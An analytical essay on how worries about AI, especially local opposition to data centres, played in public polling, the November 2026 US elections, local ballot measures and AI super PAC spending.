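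Scam victims mostly blame the criminal, who may be in another country, and no party defends fraud. A promise to fight scams is popular but probably wins a candidate few extra votes, because the opponent can promise the same thing. The issue would affect more votes if the candidates disagreed about whether banks or AI companies should compensate victims.

Political deepfakes have had a similar problem, and people may get used to them. In 2024, voters encountered a faked endorsement of Donald Trump by Taylor Swift and robocalls that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. A year later, Trump was posting AI-generated pictures of himself as pope, and Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, called the earlier fears "rather quaint".

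Campaigners don't seem to expect many votes from privacy or scams either. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on AI, has a guide for candidates called *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*. It covers the five issues the group considers most pressing: the public's lack of a say, jobs, companies' responsibility for their products, children's use of chatbots, and the secrecy around powerful new systems.

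### Britain and other countries

Support for rules is just as strong in Britain, judging by the YouGov polling that ControlAI's advisers cite in their briefings. ControlAI helped organise that polling and had an interest in the result. The polling also didn't measure how much people wanted rules compared with shorter hospital waits, so an MP can't tell from it whether anyone will lose a seat over AI.

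The widest comparison of public priorities is Gallup's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. A median of 23% named the economy as their country's most important problem, more than double the share for work, politics or safety, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Concerns about AI therefore have to compete with the cost of living for voters' attention almost everywhere.

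An unexpected event can still start a political argument about AI. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, admitted using AI tools for a second opinion on policy, and opponents immediately attacked him. His earlier call to pause the EU's AI law got much less attention abroad, though Sanders and Schneier consider that call far more important.

### When worry moves votes

Worry is most likely to affect an election when people feel a harm where they live, know whom to blame, see a difference between the parties, and hear candidates talk about it. Abortion met all four conditions in 2022. These conditions are a rule of thumb, and an issue can sometimes matter without meeting all of them.

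That June, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion after nearly fifty years, and clinics in several states soon stopped providing abortions. Voters who objected could blame justices appointed by Republican presidents. The parties took opposite positions, and Democrats campaigned hard on theirs. In August, about 59% of voters in Kansas, a solidly Republican state, voted against removing abortion rights from the state constitution.

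In 2022, 42% of registered voters told Gallup that abortion was extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to Money Talks News' *7 Big Issues for American Voters in 2022* (2022). Data centres, AI's most visible local issue, were about twelve points lower on the same kind of question in October 2026, at 30%. Abortion has since faded as a national priority. In July 2026, only 1% of adults named it as the issue that mattered most to them (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026).

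Data centres are also the part of AI that comes closest to meeting the first condition. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found 44% in favour of building them and 42% against. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from that year in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The two polls asked different questions, which may account for some of the change. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Residents can see a building site and read an electricity bill, but a graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether software took the job.

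Blame is harder to assign. When a company replaces staff with AI, workers can blame the company, the AI developer, the president or nobody in particular. Blue Rose found that 55% wanted technology companies to be financially responsible for the American jobs that AI eliminates, so many people already blame those companies. But people can't vote against a technology company, so a candidate has to persuade them that the other party is protecting it.

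By the autumn of 2026, the parties had not given voters much of a choice on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from that September in which 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The Fox News poll in April had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. Both results are close to a tie, perhaps because many voters trusted neither party. When AP-NORC offered that answer, 39% chose it, more than chose either party. Rothschild describes Trump as pushing for rapid development while other Republicans were more cautious, and Democrats as agreeing that AI was urgent but not on what to do.

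The age groups were much further apart. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. If that lasts, young people could make AI a partisan issue, whatever party leaders want.

Feiner reported in The Verge that AI was far less prominent in campaigns than in people's worries. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected it to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Data centres were again the exception. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia after promising to make them pay their "fair share" for electricity, and by 2026 candidates were rushing to shape policy on them, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

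Blue Rose has some evidence that more candidates could have gained from raising AI. In experiments with more than 1,000 videos, those that combined AI with an attack on corporations and billionaires raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. But participants watched the video to the end, answered immediately and didn't see a Republican reply. The sample script also says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF objects that this has no credible basis, and a candidate would have trouble defending it in a debate.

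Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating any campaign. He also told GZERO Media to watch for a politician who might do for AI what Trump did for trade. American factories had been losing jobs to foreign competition for well over a decade, but it took a candidate willing to break with his party's position to make trade a central issue in 2016. By that standard, AI is at an early stage as a political issue, though it is changing people's work much faster than trade did.

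### What would these votes change?

A politician who wins on one of these worries will try to address it, but that may do little about transformative AI. In March 2026 Trump signed a deal under which large technology companies would provide their own power for new data centres, according to California Insider's *AI data centers top of mind for voters as midterms approach*. If that kept electricity bills down, many angry residents would be satisfied, and the companies could train the same models in the same buildings without additional safety tests. The moratorium on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for that month would affect frontier AI more, because it could limit computing power in the US. But companies could build abroad, and a moratorium would set no requirements for how they use the computers they already have.

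If people voted on their worries about jobs, governments would probably respond with employment policy. Blue Rose found that 54% wanted the government to make sure there are good new jobs for people who lose theirs to AI, while 17% preferred direct payments. Job loss is relevant to transformative AI because cheap automation of most jobs is one way AI could meet Karnofsky's definition. A county can retrain 300 call-centre workers as nursing assistants, but retraining won't help much if AI can soon do most of the jobs people retrain for. None of these policies would help anyone correct or stop an AI system that had escaped control.

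Privacy laws would mostly limit what companies do with personal data. Misuse overlaps more with the concerns of AI safety groups. Most anti-scam laws target the scammer or the bank, but voters who fear AI-assisted cyberattacks have a direct interest in whether developers test their models for hacking ability. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover the most serious attacks.

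Voters might also get safety rules even if they vote on other issues. Keeping AI under human control is popular with both parties, so a legislator elected on electricity prices can support outside audits without much fear of angering constituents. But the legislator can oppose audits just as safely, because few people would notice. This gives organised groups more influence. One of them is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), which had raised $125 million by spring 2026 to oppose candidates who favour regulation.

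The Center for Humane Technology's guide tries to avoid this by having candidates campaign on jobs, children and safety testing together. It's a sensible approach, but a winner can still deliver the most popular part and forget the rest. Local groups, including charities, can make that harder by asking every candidate the same separate question at a public forum before the election:

> Would you vote to require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers, even if nobody ever proposed a data centre in this district?

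## Did AI decide votes in the November 2026 US elections?

On 3 November 2026, nearly every local vote on data centres went against them. It is much harder to show that AI decided a seat in Congress. Most voters opposed having a data centre near them, but very few named AI when pollsters asked what mattered most in choosing a candidate.

### Forty of forty-one

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests that day, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited development or expressed opposition to it, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They also defeated 13 measures that would have favoured data centres, seven of which were non-binding statements of support.

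Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures on election day, and the restricting side won 46 of them. Ballotpedia also reports 46 out of 47, in McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. The match is a coincidence, since Ballotpedia's count covers the whole year up to 13 November and includes six earlier votes. Lundry's election-day list is longer than Ballotpedia's, partly because it has seven moratoriums in Maine, compared with three in Ballotpedia's.

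Few of the contests were close. Across Lundry's 47 measures, the side favoring restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. The measures averaged only about 5,500 votes each, so most of these places were small. But in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% voted to lock in the city's ban, with some ballots still uncounted.

These towns weren't a random sample. Some measures reached the ballot because opponents collected signatures, and a town content with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. So we can't infer from the 40 wins in 41 towns that American towns in general would vote the same way at that rate.

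### Wilmington, Grove City and Harwood

In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters voted to overturn each rezoning. Because the project had apparently already ended, some people may have been voting against the council as much as against data centres.

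Voters in Grove City, also in Ohio, passed Issue 28 with 55% of the vote. According to Bonatesta, the measure requires voters' approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. A warehouse that crossed any of these thresholds would also need a vote.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Voters there rejected the November measure by 325 to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any more large developments. It would not have affected Applied Digital's multibillion-dollar data centre, for which the council had rezoned 320 acres in September 2025.

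Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the rules would also have applied to other businesses and been a financial burden on such a small city. The local group Voices of Harwood blamed the defeat largely on a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

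Greenwood's headline and the one on Rogelberg (2026), *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*, both described Harwood as voting in favour of data centres. That is misleading, because a voter who dislikes data centres could still have agreed with the mayor about the cost of reviews.

Lundry found a similar pattern elsewhere. The restricting side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. Five measures that only set up a procedure, including those in Harwood and Grove City, averaged 51%. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where adopting zoning was the only way to get a say over a planned data centre, the measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots, a margin of about 40 votes. Some no voters there may simply have disliked zoning. An advocate who wants a town to adopt a review process should therefore expect a much closer vote than Wilmington's.

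### Where the 1% and the 56% come from

After the election, people who thought AI had mattered and people who thought it hadn't could both quote a poll.

The 56% figure comes from NBC News' exit poll. According to Lundry, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says the question was about "AI data centers", which would be narrower. The privacy group EPIC shared an article headlined "56% Cite AI in Vote" (EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026)). The headline leaves out data centres, though the question was partly or wholly about them.

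CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. This may not be independent confirmation, because American television networks have usually shared one exit poll, and NBC and CBS both report that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

The AP Voter Poll is a separate survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. According to Lundry, about one in four called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote, close to NBC's 23%. But most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

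The 1% figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the remark without the wording of the question or the list of options, so it deserves less weight than a published questionnaire would. Still, two other polls came close to the 1% figure. In October, 3% of voters told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. TrueDot's poll of 1,952 registered voters that month also found 3% naming data centres as the most important issue in their vote, 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and might well have liked that result, but NBC had no such interest.

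| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| CBS exit polls | How much AI data centres mattered | Over half, a major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centres mattered | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
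| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

### How both can be true

Suppose two pollsters interview the same 1,000 voters. The first reads out a list of issues and asks how much each one mattered. For AI and data centres, 230 people answer "crucial" and 330 answer "major", a total of 56%.

The second pollster asks each person for the one thing that drove their vote. Everyone answers both pollsters honestly, and nobody's views change between the polls. Ten of the 560 name AI, which is 1% of the whole sample. Of the other 550, perhaps 250 name the cost of living, 150 name President Trump, 80 name corruption and 70 name the war in Iran.

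The exit poll let voters rate more than one issue as a crucial or major factor. In NBC's figures, 90% gave government corruption one of those two ratings, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. These add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

The subject also differed. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices might rate "AI and data centers" as crucial but choose the cost of living over "AI" on Cygnal's list.

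TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% of all respondents said data centres had influenced them. The 24-point difference is a good reason to distrust high figures from questions that assume an issue mattered.

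The share of voters who switched candidates because of the issue must be lower than even 33%, but none of these polls measured it. A lifelong Democrat who disliked data centres and voted for a Democrat who also disliked them could honestly say that the issue had some influence.

### Electricity bills, water, land and AI

When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, the most common answer was higher electricity bills, at 23%. Harms from AI and strain on the electricity grid each got 15%, and water use got 13%. Bills and the grid together make 38%, so more than twice as many voters were thinking mainly about electricity as about AI itself.

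A rough calculation suggests that the restricting side would have won most of the measures without the voters who were worried about AI. If 15% of its supporters had voted the other way, its share of the vote across Lundry's 47 measures would have fallen from 73% to about 62%. A few of the closest measures, such as Sprigg Township's, would have failed. This assumes that people in these towns had the same worries as TrueDot's national sample, which may be wrong for towns near a construction site.

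Other accounts of the campaigns also stress local concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills and pollution, and Black environmental organisers who had been fighting over these issues for years. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September, up from 41% a year earlier.

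Opposition to data centres depended heavily on location. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People whose main worry was superintelligence would have little reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to a distant one.

But AI was still relevant. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the Newsweek webinar that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centres would increase surveillance. Voters can have several objections at once, so a survey that records only the main one will miss some of the worry about AI. Many people also seem to have felt ignored.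 In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the same of the data centres themselves.

The results are therefore good evidence that residents want control over what companies build near them, but weak evidence of how they think companies should use the computers inside.

### Places that want the investment

Many of these votes took place because elected officials had wanted a data centre. The councils of Wilmington and Harwood each rezoned land for one, and the village of Ashville, Ohio, negotiated terms for two data centres and a gas plant before about 80% of its voters rejected the deal. The officials may have had sensible reasons. A large data centre can pay a lot of tax without adding pupils to local schools, and a town that has lost its main employer may not get a better offer.

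Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked with Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned at the webinar against treating local opposition as a national mandate. He argued that parts of the country are looking for economic development and that a national ban would be a bad idea.

In July, the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, passed two ordinances authorising up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds for a data centre project and agreements for the companies to make payments in lieu of taxes. Residents collected 425 signatures against each ordinance, and McCauley reported that both would go to a vote on 1 December. The vote concerned the financing, not permission to build.

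Towns can also ask for a veto without wanting to use it. Janesville, Wisconsin, voted to require residents' approval for any development costing more than $450 million on the site of its old General Motors plant. Some who voted yes may be glad to approve a data centre if the terms are good enough. They might also be open to an advocate's suggestion for additional terms, such as how the operator must report a security breach.

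### Did data centres help Democrats win?

Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points after calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after urging a moratorium on new data centre approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

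TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the backlash made a difference. Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll in which voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats.

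That last finding is less impressive than it looks. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If 100 voters from each party all voted for their own side, data centres would have changed no votes, yet 87 of the 149 opponents, or 58%, would have voted Democratic.

Democrats also did well almost everywhere. About four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. Two days after the election, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats. Brown and Hinojosa would have benefited from that swing whatever their views on data centres.

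There is also some evidence against the theory. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, argues that voters who opposed them punished Trump and his party. But it acknowledges that Democrats who emphasised data centres in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres by then, so Democrats could do little to set themselves apart on the issue. Campaigns may also have used the issue more in difficult races. The pattern doesn't support the idea that the advertisements won seats, though it doesn't show that they backfired either.

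Of the two politicians Mamo cites as having become more sceptical of data centres before election day, Abbott lost and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won.

### The super PACs

Two opposing networks of committees spent money to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and prominent Silicon Valley investors, opposes candidates who favour strict regulation, while Public First supports regulation. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept.

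Of that, $21.3 million went on one House race in New York City, with money on both sides. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June, but said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future spent much more cautiously in the general election. By 26 October, it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still held $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026)).

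The results were poor for the AI industry. The AI super PACs' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a partisan in this fight, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. However, the industry had won the biggest contest of the primaries.

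Some of the most dramatic figures cover cryptocurrency companies as well as AI companies. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) lists $72.5 million of general-election spending by one crypto committee, Defend American Jobs. Most of the losses were probably crypto's, so they are weak evidence about whether supporting AI companies hurt a candidate.

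### Why win rates don't show influence

A committee can have an excellent win record without changing the result of any race. If it backs 20 candidates in safe seats, all 20 will probably win, and they would have won anyway. Another committee might back ten underdogs and raise each one's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. On average, it would lose six of the ten races, which is a bad record, but it would add one seat.

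Win rates also depend on which party a committee supports. In PaidForPolitics' figures, the largest Republican committee for Senate races, SLF PAC, put 3% of its $345.1 million behind winners, while the Democratic WinSenate put 100% of its $281.5 million behind them. The difference is mostly because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. An AI committee that backed many Republicans would have done badly even if AI had not affected any votes.

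The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but this is weak evidence that the money changed the results. Donors like to back likely winners, so some of the money went to candidates who already had an advantage.

The most important effect may be on people who weren't on the ballot. A state legislator considering an audit bill knows what happened to Bores. Seeing $21.3 million spent on one primary might persuade the legislator to choose a less contentious subject, and that decision wouldn't show up in the election results. Or the legislator might see how many of the industry's candidates lost in November and become bolder. Researchers could test this by measuring whether legislators sponsor more or fewer AI bills after a large campaign against a colleague, and comparing the change with that in states without such a campaign.

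Committees can also buy goodwill from winners. Leading the Future's affiliates supported candidates from both parties, and Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, expects AI companies to keep working with both so that any regulation stays mild. For that purpose, it is reasonable to spend on the likely winner of a safe seat, who will be in office for years and may remember who helped.

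### What officials did next

The quickest response came from Hollis, Maine. The day after the election, its Select Board tightened a proposed moratorium on new and expanded data centres, lowering the threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. Residents were due to vote on 8 December on whether to adopt it for 180 days. The board was already working on the proposal, so the national results may have had nothing to do with the change.

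Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a vote for 15 December on banning data centres that use 25 megawatts or more. Stark Power plans to build one there but hasn't started. Mandan is in the same state as Harwood and its measure explicitly names data centres, so the vote should help show whether Harwood's result reflected local opinion or the ballot wording.

Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They don't take office until January, so they have only made promises so far. The promises reported from Texas are about taxes and permits, not safety tests.

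The elections may also have helped frontier safety in less visible ways. In Cygnal's polling, people who didn't vote on AI still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, so there are at least that many new state legislators, most of whom have probably never taken a position on outside audits. The experiments on advocacy suggest this is a good time to meet them.

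### Did safety groups play a part?

There is little evidence that AI safety groups played a large part in the ballot measures. The campaigners named in news reports are mostly residents and environmental or community organisers, from groups such as Voices of Harwood and the Amanecer People's Project in El Paso. Matthew Rodriguez, a co-founder of the El Paso group, told Ruddock that rural Texans had connected tax breaks for data centres with the closure of their schools, an argument that does not draw on the literature about losing control of AI.

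Individual members of safety groups may have helped in some towns without anyone reporting it, but majorities averaged above 70%, so their help is unlikely to have changed many results.

The clearest contribution from people who want AI regulation was Public First's spending on candidates, and its effect is as hard to measure as that of Leading the Future's spending. American AI safety charities couldn't legally have spent money on candidates, though they could have campaigned for a ballot measure.

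Some groups may have had good reasons to stay out. A data-centre ban in one town does little to make AI safer, and a group that helped defeat a project would find it harder to get the officials who had approved it to listen. Groups that did take part would have met hundreds of residents who already knew how to collect signatures and fill a council meeting. Advocates could still contact those residents now, as long as they say plainly that they are concerned about AI rather than the data centre itself.
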